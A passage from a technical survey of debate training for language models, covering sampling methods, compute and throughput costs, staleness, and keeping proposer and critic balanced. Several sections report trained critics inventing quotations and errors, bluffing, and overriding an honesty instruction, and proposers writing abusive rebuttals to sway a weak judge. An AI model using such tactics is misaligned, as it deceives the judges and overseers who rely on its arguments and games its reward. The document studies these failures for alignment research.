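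Kenton and colleagues avoid this growth by branching only once, a method they call prefix-then-diverge. For each problem, the trainer picks one turn uniformly at random. The policy writes one version of each earlier turn, then several responses at the chosen turn. It continues each response to the end of the debate, writing one version of each later turn. The judge scores the completed debates, and the trainer compares their rewards. Only the responses at the chosen turn contribute to the gradient.

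With $G$ responses at the chosen turn, the judge reads $G$ transcripts, however long the debate is. If the split comes at turn $k$ of $n$, the policy writes

$$(k-1)+G\,(n-k+1)$$

responses, which is never more than $Gn$. In a three-turn debate with eight responses at the split, the total is 24, 17 or 10, depending on the turn. The earlier turns come from the current policy without any selection, so the players practise on the same kinds of debate they would normally have. Each turn is chosen with probability $1/n$, so the average update is $1/n$ of the full gradient over all turns. The direction stays the same, but longer debates give each turn less training.

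This method doesn't improve credit assignment for the solution. When the split comes at the first turn, the responses share only the question, so the trainer compares solutions just as it would with role groups. Each solution still faces one sampled critique, so its reward depends partly on which critique is drawn. The method helps later turns, especially the critique in a two-turn debate, where every response in the group attacks the same solution and only the judge's votes follow. Reducing the luck in the solution's reward would require sampling several critiques of each solution, which would take more compute.

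Kenton and colleagues do not report a run that replaces prefix-then-diverge with separate debates and role means, so the practical value of prefix-then-diverge is uncertain. It is probably greatest when solutions vary widely in quality, because that is when using role means most often rewards a critique for having an easy target rather than for being good. For a first experiment, role means are enough, and a trainer that already groups responses by prompt can use them with very little new code.

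### Why a turn won

All of these methods estimate how much a turn changed the verdict. None of them can tell whether the turn did so with a good argument or by exploiting an error of the judge. Write the reward as $r=r^*+e$, where $r^*$ is the reward a faultless judge would have given and $e$ is the judge's error. The gradient then splits in the same way:

$$\nabla J=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r^*]+\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[e].$$

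A better baseline reduces the noise in the estimate of both parts, so the policy learns more quickly to make sound arguments but also to cause errors.

In the Google DeepMind run with a weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and added emphasis with bold type and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. Suppose three honest critiques of a correct solution earn 0.25 each and a fourth, with an invented quotation, earns 0.75. The mean is 0.375, so the honest critiques each have an advantage of −0.125 and the dishonest one has +0.375. Because all four attack the same solution, the advantages correctly credit the invented quotation with the higher reward, and training makes such inventions more likely.

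The same mechanism may explain why the policy exploited the judge faster when the judge had to choose between two solutions. According to Kenton and colleagues, the comparison trained the policy towards the judge's preferences more efficiently but did not help the judge recognise correct solutions.

A rebuttal lets the proposer expose a quotation the critic invented, which would lower the critic's reward. But it also adds another turn, and the verdict cannot separate the rebuttal's merits from its effect on the judge. With the weakened judge, the proposer learned to write rebuttals full of capital letters and accusations against the critic, even though the verdicts agreed better with the correct answers than in runs without a rebuttal. When the judge accepted a correct solution after an abusive rebuttal, the solution and the rebuttal received the same reward. On problems where the trainer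 compared rebuttals, the only training signal was which one the judge had preferred.

A program can catch some errors without the judge. It can search the solution for the words a critique quotes and deduct points from the critique if they are missing, much as the 2023 run at Anthropic checked quotations against the passage. That would give the critique its own reward, which the judge's error could not cancel if the penalty were large enough. But a program can't check the claim that a proof has omitted a necessary case. In debate training, the judge has to follow the mathematics to decide whether that objection is valid.

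## Transcript length, judge calls and throughput

An ordinary trainer generates one response and scores it once for each episode. A debate requires several responses, and each player must read what the other wrote before answering. In the Google DeepMind run, the judge then read the transcript eight times.

### How reading grows with the number of turns

Suppose a debate has $T$ turns of $L$ visible tokens each, and the question and instructions take up another $s$ tokens in every prompt. The player who writes turn $k$ first reads $s+(k-1)L$ tokens, so the players together read

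$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big[s+(k-1)L\big]=Ts+\frac{LT(T-1)}{2}.$$

With $L=1{,}000$ and $s=300$, the players read a total of 1,600 tokens in a two-turn debate, 3,900 in three turns and 30,400 in eight. The visible text they write grows only from 2,000 tokens for two turns to 8,000 for eight. The judge reads another $s+TL$ tokens for every vote. For eight votes on a three-turn debate, it reads 26,400 tokens, nearly seven times what the players read.

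Real turns differ in length, and a long turn adds the most tokens when it comes early, because the prompt for every later turn has to include it. If the solution has 1,000 tokens and a word limit keeps the critique to about 150, the prompts for the critique and the rebuttal total about 2,150 tokens, excluding instructions.

Much of this reading is repetition, which servers can avoid by prefix caching. The server stores the internal values that a language model computes for each token in its prompt. If a later request begins with exactly the same tokens, the server reuses those values and starts computing at the first difference. Eight votes on one transcript share their entire prompt, so the judge's server processes 3,300 tokens instead of 26,400. Eight critiques of the same solution also share their prompt, which is a side benefit of Google DeepMind's sampling method.

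Caching helps less between the players. In the prompts that Kenton and colleagues published, the role instructions come before the question and transcript, so the proposer's and critic's prompts differ in their opening words. A developer could put the shared material first and the role instructions last. Even then, the players could reuse each other's stored values only if they had the same weights, and every update would make those values obsolete, which does not happen with the frozen judge.

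### Private reasoning and separate training samples

A similar condition determines how much text the trainer has to process. *Sequence Extension*, part of the documentation for Thinking Machines' Tinker training service, describes a conversation as having the extension property if each new prompt begins with everything before it, unchanged. The trainer can then merge all the turns into one sample and process each token once. If the prompt changes in the middle, the trainer needs a new sample that repeats the earlier text, and the work grows with the square of the number of turns.

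Private reasoning breaks the extension property because the critic's prompt contains the proposer's solution but not the reasoning that preceded it. No single sequence can represent what both players read, so the trainer needs at least one sequence per player, containing that player's own reasoning and only the visible text of its opponent. If the system also removes a player's own earlier reasoning, every turn becomes a separate sample.

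Forcing the turns into one sample anyway would corrupt the update. Prime Intellect's documentation for its training software, PRIME-RL, illustrates this with a response that changes between turns. In a debate, suppose the proposer writes text $A$ and the critic receives a shortened version $A'$. If the merged sample contains $A$, the trainer computes the critic's probabilities after text that the critic never read. If it contains $A'$, the trainer computes the proposer's probabilities for text that the proposer never wrote. PRIME-RL therefore merges turns as long as the beginnings match exactly and otherwise starts a new sample, including when control passes from one agent to another.

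The extra samples add more computation when the exchange is longer. LMSYS (2026), an organisation that develops software for running language models, estimates that merging cuts training computation by an order of magnitude on programming tasks with 30 to 50 turns. Debates are much shorter. The longer format of the Qwen run had four visible turns, with private reasoning before the solution and before the first critique. If those six pieces of text are equally long, one sequence per player contains nine pieces in total, four for the proposer and five for the critic. Separate samples for the four turns, without earlier reasoning, contain twelve. The trainer therefore processes a third more text, which is a manageable increase.

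In the Google DeepMind runs, only one turn of each rollout contributes to the gradient, so there are no turns to merge in training. The drawback is that the policy has to write more responses.

### Generations per trained solution

Suppose each group contains eight responses. Single-player judge training then needs eight generations per group, all of them solutions that the policy learns from. With prefix-then-diverge sampling, a debate with a solution and a critique takes 16 generations when the trainer varies the solution and nine when it varies the critique. The average is 12.5 per group, but only half of the groups train the solution.

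| | Solution only | Solution and critique | Solution, critique and rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations per group | 8 | 16 or 9 | 24, 17 or 10 |
| Average per group | 8 | 12.5 | 17 |
| Groups that train the solution | All | One half | One third |
| Generations per trained solution | 1 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| Judge calls per trained solution | 8 | 16 | 24 |

These numbers are arithmetic from the published sampling method and an assumed group size, not figures that Kenton and colleagues report. To train eight solutions in the two-turn format, the policy needs on average two groups, or 25 generations, and $25/8\approx3.1$. The three-turn format needs three groups, or 51 generations. Each group produces eight finished debates with eight votes each, so the judge calls per trained solution rise by eight for every turn added. For $T$ turns and groups of $G$, the number of generations per trained solution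 is

$$\frac{T(T+1)}{2}+\frac{T(T-1)}{2G},$$

which grows with the square of the number of turns, before anyone counts the reading.

Playing eight separate debates and training every turn with role means would take less compute. Each trained solution would need two generations in the two-turn format and three in the three-turn format, and the judge would vote only eight times per solution, as in single-player training. Some of the extra compute at Google DeepMind goes toward a better comparison between critiques, and a developer who cares only about the solution may not want to spend it.

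Critiques also take more computation than their word limit suggests. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's visible text but not its private reasoning, so a 100-word critique may take as much computation as a full solution. Their graphs compare the methods by training step. If the methods were compared at equal computation instead, single-player training would get roughly three times as many solutions, which a developer could use for more problems or larger groups.

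### How many votes are worth buying

The number of judge votes per transcript is easy to change, and more votes make the reward less noisy. If the judge favours the proposer with probability $p$ after reading a transcript, the average of $V$ votes has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/V}$. For $p=0.5$ this is 0.5 with one vote, 0.18 with eight and 0.09 with 32. However, more votes do not correct the judge's errors. If the judge accepts a false solution 80% of the time, the average approaches 0.8 as votes are added.

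For a solution, the developer can spend the same money on more critiques instead. Let $\sigma_c^2$ again be the variance between critiques and $\sigma_v^2$ the variance between votes on one critique. If a critique costs $c_C$ and a verdict $c_J$, the least noisy reward for a given budget comes from taking

$$V^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2\,c_C}{\sigma_c^2\,c_J}}$$

votes on each critique and spending the rest on further critiques. For the earlier example of a flawed solution that earns 0.25 or 0.75 with equal probability, $\sigma_c^2=0.0625$ and $\sigma_v^2=0.1875$. If a critique costs as much as a verdict, the best number of votes is about two. Eight votes would be right only if a critique cost about 21 times as much.

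That ratio is plausible for a small judge that answers in a sentence, but less plausible for one that writes at length. At the start of the single-player runs, the judge at Google DeepMind wrote about 3,000 words per evaluation. A training step with 512 debates and eight votes per debate needs 4,096 verdicts. At 3,000 words each, the verdicts would total about 12 million words, far more than the debaters would write in a short format.

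The weakened judge with its very short verdicts may therefore also be useful in practice, since a rebuttal brought accuracy close to the normal level. This combination adds about three player generations per trained solution but removes almost all of the judge's writing. Whether it saves money depends on the sizes of the two models and the length of the players' private reasoning. The weakened judge also slowed learning, so any saving per step could disappear over the whole run.

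### The budget of a small run

A rough token budget published for the Qwen run covers the four-turn format with two pieces of private reasoning, so each debate involves six generations. It counts every generation at the 768-token maximum and includes about 200 tokens of instructions in each prompt. The average prompt also contains about two earlier pieces of text, which brings the input to roughly 10,000 tokens per debate. The players generate about 4,500 tokens, and the trainer processes about 8,000, because each player's sequence also includes the opponent's visible text.

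One training step covered 512 debates:

| | Tokens per step | Price per million tokens | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 5 million | US$0.12 | US$0.60 |
| Generation | 2 million | US$0.30 | US$0.60 |
| Training | 4 million | US$0.36 | US$1.44 |

The total is US$2.64 per step, which the team gave as about US$2.50, or US$250 for a 100-step run. This uses the Tinker service's prices at the time for a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are active for each token. Four configurations with three repeats each would cost about US$3,000. The team's first estimates left out the group size and were about ten times too low. The team also expected a larger or newer model to cost ten times as much.

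The estimate covers only the players. Even one judge call per debate would add about 1.6 million input tokens to each step, because the judge would have to read four visible turns. Prefix caching would not have changed the total much, since input accounts for less than a quarter of it. Thinking Machines also notes that Tinker does not yet charge less for cached text.

At this scale, researchers can afford to train debaters. A few hundred dollars pays for a run that can show whether a protocol works at all. A limit of 768 tokens per generation keeps the run cheap, but Kenton and colleagues criticised that limit as artificial. Making each generation ten times as long would increase every entry in the budget nearly tenfold.

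### Waiting for the slowest debate

The token budget does not include the time hardware spends idle. A critic cannot start until it has a solution, and the judge cannot start until the last turn is finished. In a synchronous system, the trainer also waits for every debate in the batch to finish before it updates the weights.

The time this wastes depends on where the system waits. Suppose a turn usually takes 20 seconds, but one in a hundred takes 200, and a batch contains 512 debates of three turns. If all solutions must finish before any critique starts, and all critiques before any rebuttal, each stage almost certainly contains a slow turn, and the batch takes about 600 seconds. If each debate proceeds at its own pace, the batch usually takes about 240 seconds, because the slowest debate usually contains only one slow turn. Most of the other debates finish after 60 seconds, so the hardware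 is still mostly idle for much of that time.

FlexMARL, a system by Jiang and colleagues, starts each response as soon as the text it depends on is ready, and moves servers from agents with short queues to agents with long ones. Debaters that share weights don't need this transfer, because the same servers can generate both solutions and critiques. The judge is a different model and needs its own servers, which are idle at the start of every step unless they have debates from another batch to process.

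Jiang and colleagues report a 7.3-fold speed-up over a simple extension of a single-agent system that handles queries one after another. Over MARTI, which was built for several agents, the average speed-up was 1.4-fold. Much of the improvement came from starting the gradient computation before the whole batch was complete. Without this, the time per sample on their merchant-assistant task rose from 126 to 256 seconds. Accuracy was nearly the same as in synchronous training (90.1% compared with 90.3%).

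*ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates rollouts in a service separate from the trainer. The trainer sends a task over the network and gets back a finished trajectory with a reward. Separate groups of workers prepare the environment, run the agent and evaluate the result, so a slow evaluation does not stop other tasks from starting. All model calls for one task go to the same server, which has already cached the earlier text. Once the trainer has enough useful samples, the service stops the remaining tasks and carries the unfinished ones over to the next round.

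On eight H100 GPUs with a 14-billion-parameter model, the service completed 0.37 programming tasks per second at 78% GPU utilisation. Giving every server the same number of tasks, regardless of its current load, reduced throughput to 0.25 tasks per second and utilisation to 42%. Waiting for every task to finish reduced them to 0.30 and 65%.

In debate training with a frozen critic, the critic and the judge would belong in the evaluation stage. The service's time limit counts only the time a task spends running, not the time it spends in a queue. This matters more for debate than for programming tasks. If queueing counted, a busy judge could cause debates to time out, and the trainer would lose the long debates that take the most effort to judge.

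### Training on older debates

Asynchronous training removes the remaining idle time by letting the policy keep generating responses while the trainer updates the weights. Its drawback is staleness, meaning that by the time the trainer uses a response, the policy that generated it is several versions old.

Long responses make this worse. Some systems interrupt them and continue under the new weights in the next step, which is called a partial rollout. The server then has to reprocess all the text so far, since its cached values were computed with the old weights. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by running several versions of the policy at once, so a long response can finish under the version that began it. Compared with synchronous training, the system produced rollouts up to 8.2 times as fast on public benchmarks. Total throughput rose less, by up to 2.12 times, because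 generation is only part of the work. In production, the system produced rollouts up to 6.2 times as fast while training a model with about 500 billion parameters on thousands of accelerators.

Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, measured what staleness does to learning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and admitted only responses that were at most a certain number of updates old. The higher the limit, the slower the early progress, and a limit of eight updates delayed it most. They also split the lag into two parts. If a rollout contains $n$ tokens, version $v_t$ of the policy wrote token $t$, the rollout finished at version $e$, and the trainer uses it at version $j$, the average lag is

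$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(j-v_t)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(e-v_t)}_{\text{while writing}}+\underbrace{(j-e)}_{\text{while waiting}}.$$

The lag from waiting grows when the policy generates rollouts faster than the trainer can process them. Discarding some of the waiting rollouts doesn't slow training, because the trainer is already fully occupied. If 160 rollouts are waiting and the target is 128, the method of Li and colleagues targets a 20% rejection rate, starting with the stalest. Rejecting purely by age would discard hard problems too often, because their solutions take longer to generate. The method therefore gives less weight to the lag from generation if the current policy still assigns the text similar probabilities. It matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time.

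In a debate, a finished solution falls further behind the current policy while the critic and the judge work. Suppose version 10 of the policy writes a solution, version 12 writes the critique, the verdict arrives at version 13, and the trainer uses the debate at version 15. By then the solution is five versions old and the critique is three versions old. In single-player training, the trainer could have used the solution as soon as the judge had read it.

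The age of the opponent creates another problem, for which single-policy systems have no remedy. To correct for an old response, trainers multiply its contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one. This corrects for what the proposer would write now, but the reward still reflects what the old critic wrote. The trainer could in principle multiply by the critic's ratio as well,

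$$\mathbb{E}_{y_2\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_2\mid q,y_1)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2\mid q,y_1)}\,r\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y_2\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}[\,r\,],$$

which gives the reward that the solution would earn on average against the current critic. But the ratio is a product over every token the critic generated, including its private reasoning. If the logarithm of the ratio varies by only 0.05 per token, then over 1,000 independent tokens its variance is 2.5. For roughly normal errors, the weighted sample is worth only $e^{-2.5}$, or about 8%, of its nominal size. It is more practical to keep the lag small.

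Jiang and colleagues argue that training several agents is more sensitive to staleness than training one, because an outdated response affects every response that depends on it. Their system avoids staleness by keeping all weights fixed until a batch is complete, so their results do not measure the harm it would do, and the other experiments train only one policy. In debate, a lag of one or two updates probably does little harm, because an opponent changes slowly over a run. The risk is greatest early in training, when Google DeepMind's critic improved fastest. A cautious developer could start critiques and verdicts as soon as possible but wait for the full batch before each update. This would keep some of the speed gain without making the players face old opponents.

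### When the judge cannot read everything

All of these figures assume that the judge can read the whole debate. Kenton and colleagues point out that a single attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, which is too long for a human to judge quickly. Transcripts of that length are also expensive for an AI judge to read. If each of 512 rollouts contained one million tokens and the judge read each rollout eight times, a step would require about 4 billion input tokens. At the input price in the Qwen budget, those tokens would cost about US$490, nearly 200 times the total cost of a step in that budget. Caching would reduce this to about US$60, if each trajectory fitted into the judge's context.

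In theory, debate can reduce how much the judge has to read, because the players can narrow their disagreement to one claim, as in the prime-counting example. In the protocol of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the verifier examines a single step of a computation with $T$ steps. The amount it reads grows with the logarithm of $T$, and the number of times it consults human judgement does not depend on $T$. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also splits a computation into steps, and is meant to solve a broad class of problems with few questions to human judges.

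In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how few bits of a debate a verifier must inspect to decide it correctly. They prove that a number of bits proportional to $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the input, is enough for every problem that debate can decide efficiently. If a logical circuit with $s$ gates can compute the answer, the verifier needs at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits, which is 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates. Intuitively, $\log_2 s$ bits are enough to name one gate, and a few more are enough to check it.

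These results measure only how much the verifier reads. In the doubly-efficient protocol, both players still have to work through all $T$ steps. Similarly, a critic of an agent trajectory has to read the whole trajectory to find the step worth disputing. If each trajectory has a million tokens and nothing is cached, the critic and eight judge votes together read nine million tokens, and debating one claim would reduce this to little more than one million. With caching, the total would fall from two million to one million, so the whole system's reading may fall by only half, even though the judge's falls by far more.

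The number of turns can also cancel the gain. Two or three turns are enough if the critic names the faulty step directly. If the players have to find it by repeatedly halving the trajectory, a million tokens split into passages of 1,000 take about ten rounds, which makes 21 turns, counting the solution and two turns per round. Google DeepMind's sampling method with groups of eight would then need about 257 generations per trained solution, all waiting for one another. Separate debates with role means would need 21 generations.

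Whether a single claim can settle the debate depends on the critic's complaint. If the critic says that a coding agent deleted a failing test at a certain step, the judge can read that step. If the critic says that the agent never ran the tests, the judge would have to read the whole transcript to confirm it, but if the agent did run them, the proposer can refute the complaint by naming the step. A complaint that the code is hard to maintain may rest on hundreds of small decisions, and no single passage proves or refutes it.

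The reward would also have to change, because the judge at Google DeepMind ruled only on the final answer. If the judge ruled on single steps, a critic could show it a mistake the agent made at step 400, for example, and leave out the correction at step 450, so the proposer needs a turn to point to the correction. The software should also copy the disputed passages directly from the trajectory, because the critic facing the weakened judge learned to invent quotations, and a judge that sees only excerpts has no other way to detect them.

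## Keeping the two players balanced

Making debates more efficient is of little use if the same player wins all of them. Training requires verdicts that still depend on what the players write, so that correct solutions win more often than false ones and sound objections win more often than empty ones. The players can be balanced without each winning half the time. If 75% of the proposer's answers are correct, a faultless judge would give the proposer 75% of its debates.

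Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that both players use the same weights so that their abilities match. This keeps the players level in the games Liu and colleagues used, where the current model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of the time against the version from 16 steps earlier. In debate, however, the two roles are different tasks. The critic reads the solution before it writes anything, and it only has to raise doubt, so the same model can win much more often as the critic than as the proposer.

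### Learning in circles

Because the opponent keeps learning, the same text earns a different reward later in the run. Two players that adapt to each other may never converge, even in a very simple game.

Suppose the proposer can hide its weak steps either in the algebra or in the case analysis, and the critic has room to check only one of them. Let $x$ be positive when the proposer favours the case analysis as a hiding place and negative when it favours the algebra. Let $y$ be positive when the critic mostly checks the algebra and negative when it mostly checks the cases. The proposer gains when the critic looks in the wrong place, so in suitable units its reward is $J=xy$. At $x=y=0$, neither player can gain by changing. The usual updates are

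$$x\leftarrow x+\eta y,\qquad y\leftarrow y-\eta x.$$

If the critic checks the algebra, the proposer moves its weak steps to the case analysis. The critic follows, the proposer moves back to the algebra, and the players circle the balanced point. They also drift away from it, because the squared distance after one update is

$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) explains this geometrically. With infinitely small steps the players would stay on a circle, but a step of finite length follows the tangent and ends outside it. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) shows that such cycles can persist even when the gradients are noisy estimates, and that players that settle may do so at a point that is not an equilibrium. According to *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence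 in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), the average of all the policies a player has used can converge even while the current policy keeps circling. To use that average, a developer would have to keep many old checkpoints and sample among them, because averaging the weights of language models does not average their behaviour.

This gives some justification for the fourfold cut in the learning rate that Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind made for stability. In the toy game with $\eta=0.1$, one lap takes about 63 updates and widens the circle by 37%. With $\eta=0.025$, a lap takes about 251 updates and widens it by only 8%, but the players learn more slowly and still circle. Kenton and colleagues report no debate run at the original rate, so nobody outside the team can tell how unstable it would have been.

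Other update rules do better in the toy game. If the critic responds to the proposer's new position instead of its old one, the quantity $x^2+\eta xy+y^2$ stays constant, so the players keep circling but stop drifting outwards. The extragradient method makes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and then applies them from the original position. Each update multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is less than one for small $\eta$, so the players spiral inwards. In debate training, the extragradient method would need two batches of debates for every update. None of the four reference runs is reported to have used it.

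So far, cycling has been more a theoretical worry than an observed problem. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles when they played checkpoints against each other, but the checkpoints they describe comparing were only 5% of the run apart, so they could have missed a slow cycle. The problem researchers have reported is that one player nearly always wins.

### When every verdict is the same

A one-sided game stops both players from learning. The table shows three groups of four debates on one question, with unanimous verdicts and a separate mean for each role.

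| Outcome | Proposer's rewards | Proposer's advantages | Critic's rewards | Critic's advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic wins every debate | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Proposer wins every debate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Proposer wins one debate | 0, 0, 1, 0 | −0.25, −0.25, +0.75, −0.25 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | +0.25, +0.25, −0.75, +0.25 |

The four losing solutions in the top row may differ greatly in quality, but the update treats them alike. *ExTra* (2026) shows that only the penalty for drifting from the starting model, if the trainer uses one, can still change the weights. That penalty could eventually weaken a critic that had learned a winning trick, but it would also undo some of what the proposer had learned.

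If the critic wins each debate with probability $p$, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability that all $G$ rewards in a group are identical as

$$P=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

With eight debates in a group, this is 0.8% when $p=0.5$, 43% when $p=0.9$ and 92% when $p=0.99$. Training therefore tolerates a moderate advantage quite well but deteriorates quickly as the advantage grows. Averaging several judge votes helps, because a solution that wins one vote in eight still scores higher than one that wins none.

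Single-policy trainers have the same problem with questions that are too easy or too hard. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes a common remedy from the DAPO algorithm, which discards groups with identical rewards and samples replacements. On average this takes $1/(1-P)$ groups for each useful one, or about 1.8 when $p=0.9$ and 13 when $p=0.99$. It can take more in practice. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a paper on models that rate image quality, reports that 15.75% of groups had identical rewards under ordinary GRPO. Replacing them should take about 19% more samples according to the formula, but DAPO used 87% more and lengthened each epoch by about 39.5%. The researchers went back to GRPO for that reason, although DAPO had given better results.

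Resampling would be even less worthwhile in debate, because every replacement needs two players and a judge. It also does not fix the cause of the imbalance, because it concentrates training on the few questions that the weaker player still sometimes wins.

### How the critic took over

In the preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind, critiques had no word limit. They grew much longer during training, and the critic soon won on almost all prompts. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards long answers. The policy starts out solving almost two thirds of the problems, so if its accuracy was still near that level when the critic began winning almost every time, most of the critic's wins came against correct solutions.

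Their blog post adds that accuracy collapsed in these experiments. Identical rewards cannot explain the collapse, because they produce zero advantage, which leaves the policy unchanged. Either the proposer was rewarded for something other than correctness in its few remaining wins, or training the critic damaged the weights that both players share. Kenton and colleagues publish no figures that would distinguish between these explanations.

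The Qwen run went wrong more gradually. Its critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, general terms without identifying an error, for example by declaring that the solution did not meet the standard of a complete proof. In the four-turn format, the critic also learned to say in its first critique that the solution appeared correct and then to call it incorrect in its final turn. This is a sensible way to win, because the first critique gives the proposer nothing to rebut and the proposer cannot answer the final one. Agreement between the verdicts and the correct answers fell sharply after about 50 steps with the weak Llama judge, and fell more slowly and by less with the stronger Qwen judge.

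The proposer's accuracy kept rising in this run, which shows that the group comparison can work even when the players are very unbalanced. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 1% of false ones, and a group contains four of each. All eight lose in about 63% of such groups, and the proposer learns nothing from those. In the rest, at least one winner is correct 93% of the time, so learning is slow but still goes in the right direction.

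### Limits on the critic's words

Kenton and colleagues fixed the imbalance mainly by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. The critic's prompt states the limit, and the trainer subtracts a penalty proportional to the excess. If a critique has $n$ words, the limit is $W$, and the penalty per extra word is $\lambda$, the critic's total reward is

$$r_C=1-r-\lambda\max(0,\,n-W).$$

This penalty discourages long critiques without imposing a hard cap. The critic still gains from writing 50 extra words if they raise its expected vote share by more than $50\lambda$. The penalty also helps when the critic wins every debate in a group. The verdicts are then all the same, so the critiques' rewards differ only by the length penalty, and training shortens the critiques until the proposer has a chance of winning again.

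All three limits worked about equally well. With the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The comparison with unlimited critiques is weaker evidence because it comes from preliminary experiments without published results.

With the length limit, the critic may not be able to explain a subtle error. In the debate about the minimum of an expression, the critic uses only about 70 words. It states that a certain cubic equation has one real root, not the three positive roots the proposer needs, but doesn't show why. A judge that can work this out for itself needs no further explanation. For a weaker judge, or an error that depends on several steps, the missing explanation might decide the verdict. Kenton and colleagues consider this a drawback and suggest that stronger judges might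 allow longer critiques.

The penalties for broken format are harsher. A response without a valid private reasoning section receives −1 instead of its usual reward, and a solution without a properly marked final answer also receives a negative score. An ordinary loss earns zero, so a losing player cannot gain by ignoring the format. But a single penalty can determine the advantages of a whole group. If seven solutions lose and an eighth receives −1 for breaking the format, the mean reward is −0.125 and each losing solution receives an advantage of +0.125, so the update reinforces correct format but not better mathematics. Kenton and colleagues report no run without these penalties, so their effect on balance is unknown.

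### Who speaks last

The critic spoke last in both formats of the Qwen run, and the team behind the run considers this one of the two main causes of the empty criticism. The other is that the critic gains from any rejection, even when the solution is correct.

Adding a rebuttal gives the proposer the last word instead of the critic. The extra turn takes more compute, and at Google DeepMind it helped only with the weakened judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, without training, most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position and rebuttals made the verdicts neither better nor worse. A rebuttal therefore seems useful mainly after training has taught the critic to bluff. But the proposer then learns to abuse the last word too, and it did so by writing in capital letters and making accusations against the critic.

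Google DeepMind already warned the judge against most of this in its prompt. In debates with a rebuttal, the judge was told to ignore the order of the arguments and any persuasive language, and to remember that the critic looks for flaws even in correct solutions. The weakened judge was still easily swayed in debates without a rebuttal, where its prompt contained similar warnings. Kenton and colleagues suggest that other rules in the prompt might help, but they haven't tested any.

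The team behind the Qwen run proposed that both players write their final statements simultaneously, so that neither can reply to the other, but had not tested this when they published. Arnesen and colleagues did train debaters who spoke simultaneously, but they did not compare this with taking turns. The change would prevent the critic from tailoring its final statement to the proposer's, but the critic could still save its real objection for the end, when the proposer can't answer it. To prevent that, the judge would have to disregard objections that first appear in a final statement. The judge also has to read one statement before the other, although a developer could easily reverse the order for half of the votes.

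Giving both players the same role would remove the asymmetry. Each would propose a solution, and the judge would choose between them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* abandoned this format early because players had no incentive to engage with each other when the judge looked only at the quality of each final answer. The Qwen team also tried it and found that both players often gave essentially the same solution, then agreed or argued about minor details.

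### An instruction to be honest

Telling the critic not to make empty objections, the simplest remedy, did not work for Google DeepMind. Its default prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" whose primary duty was to the truth, and described misleading the judge as a failure of its role. Training overrode this instruction, and the critic ended up attacking nearly every solution, just as it did with a prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution.

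This is unsurprising given the rewards. If the solution is correct and the critic confirms it, all eight votes go to the proposer and the critic receives zero. If the critic instead complains that the question doesn't specify real or complex numbers, it may win one of the eight votes, for a reward of 0.125. In a group with four confirmations and four such complaints, each complaint has an advantage of +0.0625 and each confirmation −0.0625. These advantages are small, but they favor complaining on every correct solution, so the critic is never rewarded for honestly confirming one. Allowing draws could have reduced the penalty for conceding, but preliminary experiments with draws did no better than single-player judge training.

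A player told to be dishonest also stayed dishonest when dishonesty earned reward. Kenton and colleagues told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The proposer stopped following the instruction, as it had with the normal judge, but the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge kept believing them. The proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic.

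In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie, because developers will use only the proposer's first response. This is reasonable as long as correct solutions keep winning more often than false ones. But they also admit that their critic didn't fully fit the comparison, because it pointed out real mistakes but also demanded that the judge reject solutions for supposedly catastrophic flaws.

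### Prover–estimator debate in practice

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes the rules of the game rather than restricting the players. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to check. In theory, the prover benefits from playing honestly if small errors in the probabilities do not overturn the main claim and the estimator responds nearly as well as possible.

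Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with separate weights, to play this game in *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper. The main claim was that a given answer to a QuALITY question was correct. Larger commercial models checked the final claims several times and took a majority vote. The estimator learned after each of up to 100 iterations by minimising $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is its stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The prover learned by GRPO every fifth iteration.

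Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6, and in a sample transcript from a larger model its probabilities remained near 0.5 even though it had the passage in its prompt. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters gave similarly noisy results. The largest needed 200 GB of GPU memory and four days for 120 iterations.

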